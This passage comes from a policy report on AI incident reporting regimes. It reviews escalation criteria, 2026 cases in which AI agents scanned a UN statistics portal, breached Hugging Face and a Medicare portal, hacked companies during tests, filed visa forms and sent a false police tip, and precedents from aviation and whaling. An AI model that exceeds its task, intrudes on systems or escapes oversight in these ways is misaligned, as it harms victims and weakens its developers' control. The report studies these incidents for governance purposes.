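4. Pattern. Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
5. Harm. Which recognised category does the harm belong to, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
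6. Cross-border spread. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility. Has permanent damage in one jurisdiction had effects in others?
8. Near miss. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, either because an immediate trigger applies or because severe harm is spreading across borders. "Alert" means others should receive information or help. "Discard" means no international response is needed. The immediate triggers are modeled on the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to always report certain diseases.

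Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten cases, asking what an assessor would have known at different times and which criterion would have applied.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with an AI coding tool | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexual deepfakes | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate |
| Russian-funded influence campaigns | Escalate |
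| Propaganda websites that contaminated chatbots' training data | Escalate |
| An exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| An agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Military targeting with AI | Discard |
| A company's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

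The framework works best on the espionage case, which had a clear beginning, obvious severity and an identifiable role for AI. That is encouraging, but ten cases chosen by the people who designed the criteria can't show how often an assessor would miss a real emergency. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different judgements.

The school shooting shows a gap that better thresholds would not close. OpenAI's internal systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations. The framework excludes the case because AI did not cause the attack, which is correct by the framework's own logic. Many people would still expect a warning system to deal with a company that has information about a coming attack. Governments would need a separate rule for that, probably under national law, because it concerns what a company must tell the police about its customers.

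In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a plain-language summary of the framework, Gomez and Machado also stress that a trigger is useless if nobody holds the data to apply it. They recommend walking through real kinds of incident and marking who could see what at each stage. Under the pattern criterion, for example, one company may know about three intrusions by its own agents, but only somebody who receives reports from several companies could notice thirty with the same cause. This is a strong argument for a shared office, even one with few powers.

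### Harms that accumulate

Slow harms are the framework's main weakness. At the peak of one deepfake case, users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. An assessor might rate a single image at severity level 2 or 3, well below the threshold for escalation. European and Californian law treat incidents individually and have no working rule for combining them. The pattern criterion allows assessors to combine such cases, and EU financial regulation already requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

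Adding cases together does not fully solve the problem, because the severity scale must also reflect their combined harm. Gomez and colleagues list both the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots as escalated, but report that neither reached level 4 in any single category when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. A stricter assessor applying the same criteria could have declined to escalate either.

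Continuous harm is even harder for an incident system to handle. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can say when this incident began or when it will end, and it always meets the cross-border criterion because the users live all over the world. Officials will learn to ignore it if it triggers an escalation every day, but if it never triggers one, the system misses one of the larger harms it was meant to detect.

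Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance, where companies expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and report abnormal changes. Suppose the normal level is 0.07 per cent of users and the tolerance is a rise of one fifth. An alert would go out at 0.084 per cent, which would mean about 100,000 more people affected if the number of users stayed the same.

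This method works well for noticing that something has become worse, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the original level was acceptable. Half a million people at risk would become the baseline. Developers also measure different things. Anthropic, for example, has studied conversations that could "disempower" users, a category that overlaps with OpenAI's but isn't the same. Until the companies agree on definitions, each will in effect set its own normal level.

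### Who gets the warning, and what stays confidential

The owner of an affected system needs nearly all the details, including the time, the addresses the agent used, the weakness it found and how to close it. Operators of similar systems need enough detail to check their own. Other governments need to know that the incident happened, how serious it is and whether to expect more. A fuller public account can wait until operators have had time to repair the weakness, but it should have a fixed date. Otherwise, a company could keep an embarrassing report secret forever by calling it sensitive.

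The secure channels that Altman proposed to the Security Council would suit the first two groups. It would be easy to limit such channels to rich countries and large companies, which already have experts. But a small country's statistics office may run the same software as a large country's and is less likely to have anyone watching it at night. The office that runs the incident system should therefore send alerts by default to a contact point in every member country, and help countries that lack the staff to act on them.

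Three other kinds of information need protection. Employees who report an incident may lose their jobs if their employer identifies them, so the system should accept confidential reports and perhaps anonymous ones, although investigators can't ask follow-up questions if they can't reach the reporter. An agent's logs may contain users' private conversations. A report may also reveal how a company trains or deploys its models, which competitors would like to know. The office can share when an attack happened and what repair is needed without disclosing any of the protected information.

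### The UN Trade and Development case

In September 2026, UN Trade and Development disclosed that OpenAI had notified it of a "rogue AI model" that had targeted its public statistics site, UNCTADstat, more than 16,000 times between April and June. According to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), the agency found no compromise of confidential information and no disruption of the service. The incident is a useful test for a warning system because the behaviour was worrying but the harm was slight.

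Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent engineer, had reconstructed the activity from outside. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | The activity begins |
| 19 June | The activity ends |
| Before 26 September | Howard-Jones tells the agency's security team about a weakness in the site |
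| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents behaved unexpectedly on American government websites |
| 26 September | Howard-Jones publishes the findings |
| By 27 September | OpenAI says it has contacted the UN to offer a briefing |
| By 28 September | The agency discloses OpenAI's notice |

The public learned of the activity 166 days after it began and 99 days after it ended. The agents were trying to get public data, and they kept trying after the site refused some of their requests. Howard-Jones stopped short of calling this hacking. Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford, said it almost counted as hacking, according to *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻.

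None of the main laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the case. It does not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, because nobody was hurt, no infrastructure broke down and no serious damage occurred. The EU's code of practice comes closest, with a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but an agent that collects public statistics too aggressively has probably not caused one. In California and New York, the only category that does not require harm is a model's deception of its own developer, and the known behaviour was directed at the UN's website. California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour deadlines therefore did not apply unless OpenAI's internal review found that the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

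The case also falls outside the OECD's definition, which likewise depends on harm. The proposed reporting agreement between the United States and China would not cover it either, because it reached none of the agreement's thresholds.

The criteria of Gomez and colleagues lead to a different result. The case passes both filters, because AI caused the activity and no exclusion applies. Under the immediate triggers, the question is whether OpenAI had lost control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses that term for when people can no longer reliably direct, restrain or stop an autonomous system. If OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment but did not know what they were doing, it had failed to supervise them, which is not quite the same as losing control. In the stress test, an agent's attack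 on a software maintainer led only to an alert, so a strict reading of the trigger seems closer to what Gomez and colleagues intended. On a looser reading, the OpenAI case would have required escalation on the day OpenAI noticed it.

The pattern criterion makes the case look more serious. AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports the company's disclosure of 25 September, and 澎湃新闻 names the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies concerned. Including the Medicare portal, OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on the websites of at least four public bodies. An assessor who found a common cause would judge the incidents together. Taken together, the criteria would still lead to an alert rather than an escalation. Nothing publicly known about the four incidents suggests severe harm, and the damage does not appear to be permanent,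 but the near-miss criterion applies because any public body with a data portal could have been next.

Suppose the near-miss duty had existed, giving OpenAI 72 hours to send its first notice and the international office another 48 to check it and warn others. The timing of the alert would then have depended almost entirely on when OpenAI noticed the incident.

| If OpenAI had noticed on | First notice due by | Alert out by |
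|---|---|---|
| 13 April, the first day | 16 April | 18 April |
| 19 June, the last day | 22 June | 24 June |
| 26 September, when Howard-Jones published | 29 September | 1 October |

An alert on 18 April would have reached Australia at least six weeks before an agent got into the Medicare portal in June. Australian engineers might have used it to look for similar activity, though nobody can know whether they would have found the weakness in time. An alert in October would have contained only information already available in newspapers.

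The activity would have been difficult to notice on the first day. It averaged about 240 requests a day, which is few for a busy website and even fewer for a company that runs huge numbers of agents. UNCTADstat's own limits stopped 82 requests, about one in 200, and these must have looked to the agency like requests from any other automated program. OpenAI had a better chance of noticing because it could have compared its agents' activity with the tasks it had given them. If a daily check had caught the activity within a week, the alert would still have gone out in April.

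The agency responded by calling for mandatory reporting. But a mandate that used the current European or Californian definitions would probably not have required OpenAI to report this case.

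## Whether companies and governments report without the threat of penalties

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell UN Trade and Development about its agents, but it did so at about the time an outside engineer published the evidence. Supporters of monitoring first can point to the notice, and supporters of early enforcement can point to its timing. An international office can open without penalties if companies will report what they know without any threat, but it will mostly receive information that is about to come out anyway if they report only what others are about to find. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far, although they are a biased sample because they exclude any that companies managed to hide.

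### Who told whom, and when

The table gives the main dates in 2026. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Company knew | Notice to an authority or victim | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July | By July | EU authorities, by 18 September at the latest | July |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
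| Google's Gemini and three companies | – | – | – | After nearly two months |
| Anthropic's model and the visa forms | May and August | – | By October | October |
| Anthropic's model and the false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. According to Information Age, they show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation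 first. A deadline for a short first notice might have saved most of those 29 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before them unless the law had also made OpenAI search its logs sooner.

The Australian government was also slow, and governments have their own reasons to hesitate over reports about their weak servers. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Meanwhile, government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready to. The public, including anyone who ran a similar portal, learned of the breach 13 days after the email.

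In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found this in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic also told the American government that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The company reported both incidents unprompted, which counts in favour of voluntary reporting, though officials had processed none of the applications and the company had little to lose by reporting.

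Google's case is less encouraging. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A company can reasonably tell its victims long before it tells everyone else, but unless someone warns them separately, the operators of other systems with the same weakness hear about the attack only when the public does.

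OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach much more quickly, in the month it happened. It later published a technical report and let an outside group investigate. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own engineers and logs, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on secrecy. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents had also hacked companies during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

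The companies behind this run of disclosures may have known about the incidents and spoken up once discovery seemed likely, or they may not have known because they had never looked. The second explanation fits Anthropic better, since it found its incidents by searching 481 million transcripts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes. It then invited METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate under an agreement that Anthropic says runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent. This is more openness than any law required, though it leaves Anthropic with a say in when the investigation ends.

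### What California and the EU did

California had a reporting law in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials said the breach did not meet its threshold. OpenAI could apparently have kept quiet without breaking any Californian reporting rule. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold, and that Illinois, like New York, will use essentially the same definition from the start of 2027. No federal law clearly requires a report either. Prosecutors would have trouble using the main federal law on computer crime, because they would have to prove somebody intended the unauthorised access.

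OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The breach caused none of the harms on the AI Act's list of serious incidents. The European Commission has advised that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its advice isn't binding.

The Commission is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, but as of 6 December it had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Some accounts use stronger wording. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU in October as "investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta say that the AI Office "opened an investigation". Bloomberg's sources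 expect formal proceedings in December or January. If the Commission then finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents about their incidents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand on 9 October. On the same day, the expert panel that advises on the AI Act held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European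 Commission.

By late November the Commission, which regulates a market of some 450 million people, was still asking two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are fairly good evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps and that a regulator needs some power to ask again. The replies are not public, so it is unknown how much more the formal requests produced.

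Any fine would probably be for something other than failing to report. According to Stanciuc, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers this, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. If the Commission does fine OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, it will be punishing an incident that the company reported. The AI Office would have heard of the breach anyway, because OpenAI had already made it public, but a company whose incident is still secret might conclude that reporting could lead to a fine.

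### When reporting pays

A short calculation helps to explain this record. Suppose a company knows about an incident that nobody outside has noticed. If it reports, it expects to lose C in contracts, lawsuits and embarrassment. If it stays silent, others find out anyway with probability p, and the company then loses C plus an extra penalty K for having hidden the incident. A company that cares only about these losses reports when

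C < p(C + K).

If C is 10 and p, the chance of discovery, is 0.2, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.2K, so K must exceed 40. The table shows how this minimum changes with p.

| Chance of being found out (p) | With C = 10, the penalty for concealment must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 |
| 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | about 1 |

If K is zero, the company never gains by reporting. Even if discovery is certain, it loses 10 whether or not it reports.

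Yet OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents that no law clearly covered. One reason is that K is rarely zero, since customers and governments often forgive a failure more readily than a cover-up. Albanese complained to Altman about the delay as well as the breach. Some executives presumably also think they ought to warn people, or want a reputation for candour when they ask governments to regulate their competitors. The formula leaves out these motives unless they are counted as lowering C. The disclosure over Hugging Face, which could have found out for itself, was a month quicker than the one over a statistics portal whose owner had noticed nothing. The formula fits that difference, but two cases are weak evidence for it.

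California's law caps the fine at $1 million for each violation. With a 0.2 chance of discovery, K has to be more than four times C, so this fine would persuade a purely self-interested company to report only if disclosure cost it less than $250,000. Losing one government contract could cost far more than that. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to outweigh disclosure costs of up to $150 million. In both places the penalty applies only if the law requires the report, so if the law defines reportable incidents narrowly, K is zero for most of what happened in 2026, even if the fine is large.

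A company can also choose to delay its report. A fixed fine gives a company that has already missed the deadline no extra reason to report tomorrow instead of next month. A fine that grows each day until the company reports would give it a reason to report sooner.

Legislators can also change p and C. If investigators raise the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.5, the necessary penalty drops from 40 to 10. The AI Office has tried to enlist outsiders to help with discovery. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers, another for public complaints, and a channel for businesses that build products on somebody else's model. These should help, because the office has few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its evaluation unit at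 36. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complain that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and ask for the capacity to verify them.

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting. Since it protects only companies that come forward, C falls on the left-hand side of the formula but stays at 10 on the right. If reporting now costs 5, the company compares 5 with 0.2 × (10 + K), so K has to exceed only 15. If reporting costs less than 2, the company comes out ahead by reporting even with no extra penalty for concealment.

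It is hard to protect companies from the legal consequences of reporting candidly. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this would be very useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A regulator can promise not to use the report itself, but its promise doesn't bind a private claimant. The problem is worse across borders, because an American safe harbour would not stop the EU from imposing a fine or an Australian court from awarding damages. An international agreement could protect companies in every country that joins it, which national laws cannot do separately.

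All of this applies only to incidents that the company knows about. A law that punishes concealment may give a company a reason not to search its logs, because it can't conceal an incident it never found. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose shared infrastructure to make reporting less burdensome, and strong standards for handling conflicts of interest. They also want duties along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model, which other people can download and run themselves, often can't observe what it does afterwards. Raising the fine won't produce a report if nobody in the chain keeps records.

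### GovAI's recommendations and the American guidance

GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, published a policy brief on these weaknesses on 18 September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, written by Zaheed Kara, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so these should have played a larger part. Kara makes seven recommendations:

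1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a company's internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbour arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
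7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The changes to coverage would have made the most difference in 2026. A law that covered tests and near misses would have settled whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. A penalty for concealment can apply to such incidents only if the law requires companies to report them.

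Attribution and preserved data raise the chance of discovery. The administrator of a statistics portal who sees strange requests has little reason to write to an AI company unless something identifies the sender as that company's agent. The company can then confirm the suspicion from its logs, if it still has them. Independent investigations also make discovery more likely, and they check the company's own account. OpenAI had allowed one into the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI says that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

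The last recommendation gives people a reason to read the reports. According to GovAI, the EU does not routinely require developers to share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry, so one company can repeat another's mistake. A company is also more likely to put effort into a report if it expects useful ones in return.

None of the seven sets the size of a penalty. That is defensible in a brief about what regimes should cover, but a company that expects a trivial fine will have little reason to report, even if reporting is mandatory. The safe harbour also needs careful drafting, because if it excuses every reported failure, a careless company can escape penalties just by reporting.

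The American government moved in the same direction in October, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms. In Hoefer's account, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how developers should do so. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They were CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards.

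The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the term covers events that would be only near misses under a definition based on harm. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page. The agencies treat those mainly as ordinary cybersecurity problems. An event can be both a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer or its data is the target, and a control incident, in which the AI system is the source.

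A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that found a way out of its test environment, and stopped only because an engineer happened to unplug the machine, would presumably qualify. Companies can share reports of both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The agencies also want them to keep logs that nobody can alter without being detected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen the controls before the system resumes work.

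This definition fits the incidents of 2026 much better than California's does. It covers the visa applications well and seems to cover the breach of Hugging Face too. But the practices are voluntary, so a company that ignores them has broken no rule and the federal agencies can't penalize it. California did have a penalty, but its definition missed these events. The task force's "must" may still influence companies, since few AI companies want a quarrel with the White House, but how much will depend on who is in office and how friendly the company is with them.

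### Punishing silence and punishing the incident

A government can punish companies for hiding incidents without punishing them for the unsafe conduct that led to those incidents. For example, it could impose no fine for an incident reported within 72 hours, but fine a company that hid one. This would still put monitoring first, because the government would enforce only the duty to report.

The formula gives a reason to keep the two apart. Suppose the government adds a safety fine, S, of 20 for the incident itself, which the company must pay whether it reports the incident or someone else exposes it. The total cost of disclosure rises from 10 to 30. With a 0.2 chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment must now exceed 120, three times the earlier figure. Supporters of monitoring first are right to fear that safety penalties can stop companies from reporting.

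The result reverses if the government waives the safety fine for companies that report. A company that reports loses 10, while one that stays silent risks losing 10, the safety fine and the penalty for concealment. It reports when

C < p(C + S + K),

or, with these numbers, when 10 is less than 0.2 × (30 + K). K then needs to exceed only 20, half of what was necessary with no safety fine at all. If the safety fine were more than 40, the government would need no separate penalty for concealment. A promise of leniency is worth something only to a company that would otherwise face punishment.

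Waiving the fine for developers that report incidents weakens the safety rule, because a developer that knows it can always escape the fine by reporting will spend less on preventing incidents. Governments could limit the waiver to honest mistakes, first offences, or cases without serious harm. Each limit protects safety a little better but makes some companies more nervous about reporting.

Companies will share some useful information without the threat of penalties. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from a formal notification to an authority about a particular incident. Companies benefit from the exchange because each learns from the others and can leave out whatever embarrasses it,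 but they would rather not send formal notifications. An international office could therefore receive much general advice voluntarily and still learn late about the most serious intrusion.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation relies on both candour and punishment, although it is the usual example of candour without punishment. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

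The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can suspend their licences, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began to collect the reports instead. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share anything. They have received more than two million reports.

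The immunity is narrow. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines have a separate legal duty to notify investigators of accidents immediately.

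A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude therefore spends half an hour on a form and gains protection from a suspension that could cost weeks of pay. Without the threat of suspension, filling in the form would help only other pilots. Many would still do it, and many reports concern hazards for which nobody could have punished the sender, so immunity can't explain all the reporting. But the system was added to enforcement that already worked, so we can learn little from its success about what happens where there is no enforcement.

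Voluntary reporting on its own has a weaker record. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET also describes how the American government moved from soft standards to mandatory reporting in parts of cybersecurity. For AI, it recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with an independent body to investigate significant incidents.

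AI companies would find it harder than most pilots do to meet aviation's conditions for immunity, which include reporting within ten days and having no violations in the previous five years. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after its staff had recorded the breach. A company that runs enormous numbers of agents may also have several violations in five years, and would lose its protection just when regulators most wanted to hear from it. Governments might do better to grant immunity once for each kind of failure, so that a company could safely report a new problem but would not be protected if it kept reporting the same one. They could still have companies report to an office that, like NASA, cannot punish anyone, and let national regulators penalize companies that fail to report.

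### Soviet whaling reports

A government that controls the evidence and can't be punished for lying may report false figures, as the Soviet Union did under the 1946 whaling treaty. Each state supervised its own fleet, punished its own whalers and sent its catch figures to a statistical bureau in Norway. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set the catch limits, could not fine a member. Soviet factory ships carried Soviet inspectors, and from 1948 officials kept true figures for the state planners and sent false ones abroad.

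The Soviet Union hid many of its whale catches for decades. Outsiders had suspicions, but the scale became clear only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov disclosed it and former whaling scientists produced records they had kept. Soviet fleets had killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere, but the Soviet Union had reported only about 2,700. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham later estimated that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales of all species in the twentieth century, of which about 180,000 went unreported.

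In the formula, p was close to zero on a ship in the Antarctic with only Soviet citizens aboard, and K was whatever embarrassment might follow. The crews had a strong incentive to underreport, because the IWC used the catch figures to decide when the season had to end. A true report would have stopped the hunt, and Soviet crews earned bonuses for exceeding their production targets. It is much harder to separate the duty to report from the safety rule when the report itself triggers the rule. The same difficulty would arise with a duty to disclose the size of every training run under a treaty that banned runs above a limit.

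States began discussing putting foreign observers on whaling ships in the 1950s, but the scheme started only in 1972. Large-scale falsification mostly ended around then. The observers probably deserve much of the credit, although whales had also become scarce, so there was less to hide. The scheme added no new fines, but with foreigners able to count the whales on deck, the Soviet Union could no longer expect to keep a large illegal catch secret.

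Most AI incidents leave traces in both the developer's logs and the victim's computers, so developers have less control over the evidence than the Soviet whaling fleet did. An incident that stays inside a laboratory leaves traces only in the developer's logs. An international office that relied on reports alone to learn of such incidents would be in much the same position as the bureau in Norway that collected the fleet's catch reports. To check those reports, it would need the states that host the laboratories to let outsiders inspect the logs.

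## International regimes in which monitoring came before binding controls

In the best-known precedents for monitoring first, scientists built shared systems for measuring acid rain, the ozone layer, nuclear tests and climate change before states agreed on the main binding limits. It is less clear whether the measurements brought about the limits or only preceded them. It also matters for these precedents that anyone can sample the air that blows out of a country, while inspectors need a government's permission to read the logs inside a laboratory.

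These systems also differ from an AI incident service because they measured a continuing harm or monitored for a forbidden act, so they could work even if the people responsible reported nothing. Some of them amount to compliance verification systems that scientists built before there were rules to comply with.

### Acid rain

By the 1960s fish were dying in Scandinavian lakes because sulphur from burning coal and oil had made the rain acid. According to IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, a Swedish study for the UN's 1972 environment conference and an OECD investigation from 1972 to 1975 prepared the way for a shared measuring programme. The OECD's work showed that emissions in one European country measurably worsened the air and rain in others, but the OECD had no members in the Soviet bloc. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe had members on both sides of the Cold War,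 and it started the shared programme, EMEP, in August 1977.

*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects the memories of officials and scientists who took part in the programme. Each country paid for its own measuring stations. The UN Environment Programme paid part of the costs of the coordinating centres in the West, and the centre in Moscow had separate funding. In 1984 governments adopted a binding protocol to finance the programme in the long term, before they had a binding agreement to cut pollution.

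EMEP's modellers used emissions and weather data to calculate how much of each country's sulphur fell on every other country. They estimated that 74,300 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway in 2000, of which 3,700 tonnes came from Norway itself and 13,300 tonnes from Britain.

The Soviet government refused to supply a detailed map of its emissions because the map would have shown where its industry was. Instead, it offered to calculate how much pollution crossed each 150-kilometre segment of its western border, and the other governments accepted. AI companies might accept a similar compromise and report what their agents did to other people's computers, but not how they trained the agents.

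The first results came in late 1978, while governments were arguing about whether to negotiate a treaty. The British delegation had doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet negotiator, recalls that the data "put the United Kingdom's delegation in a corner". EMEP's own history (2012) also traces the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which states signed in November 1979, to the earlier measurements. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish official, gives more weight to the Cold War. He thinks East and West wanted a harmless subject to cooperate on, and that most governments made sure the result would require little of them.

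The convention demanded little: its members promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution, with no figures or dates. It became a model for framework conventions, which leave binding limits to later protocols, but Western governments had deliberately kept out any article on future protocols. Supporters of monitoring first cite this case, but the treaty did not commit its members to a second stage.

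The second stage came in July 1985, when about twenty countries signed a protocol to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. The decisive change had come in West Germany, whose government had resisted the convention but became one of the main supporters of cuts after magazines reported in the early 1980s that forests were dying. German engineers could also offer equipment that removed 80 to 95 per cent of the sulphur from power station smoke.

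EMEP had little to do with the choice of 30 per cent. Its measurements had shown where the sulphur went but not how much each country ought to cut. Dieter Jost, a German delegate, remembers that a very simple calculation convinced officials during one afternoon and evening in Munich in 1984. Kakebeeke, who took part for the Netherlands, concludes that publicity about the forests led to the first firm reductions. Björkbom suspects that the Soviet government also supported the proposal in order to divide NATO during the quarrel over American missiles in Europe. All three were proud of the convention, which makes it more believable when they say its science had little influence.

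Every member met the 1993 target, and together they cut emissions by more than half. Some countries outside the protocol did about as well. The Soviet Union had already planned to cut sulphur dioxide emissions in its European territory by at least 43 per cent, largely by switching from coal and oil to gas. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states sign treaties they expect to comply with easily. EMEP mattered more to the protocols that followed. From 1994 governments set different limits for different countries, based partly on how much acid the soil and water could absorb, so they needed to know where each country's pollution fell.

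The Implementation Committee, which reviews compliance, was set up only in 1997, twenty years after EMEP began, and it cannot impose penalties. By the end of 2003 it had taken up ten cases. States had reported themselves in five, the secretariat had referred the other five, and no state had accused another. The committee found seven breaches and asked the governments concerned for timetables, in language that ranged from "note with concern" to "strongly urge".

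This gentle pressure worked well for reporting but less well for reducing pollution. Emission data under the first sulphur protocol went from 86 per cent complete in 1998 to 99 per cent in 2003. But in 2001 the committee found that a third of the members of a protocol on volatile organic compounds, which come from solvents and fuels, were failing to comply.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. States responded with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which provided for research, observation and the exchange of information but did not limit any chemical. Unlike the air pollution convention, it set out a procedure for adopting protocols.

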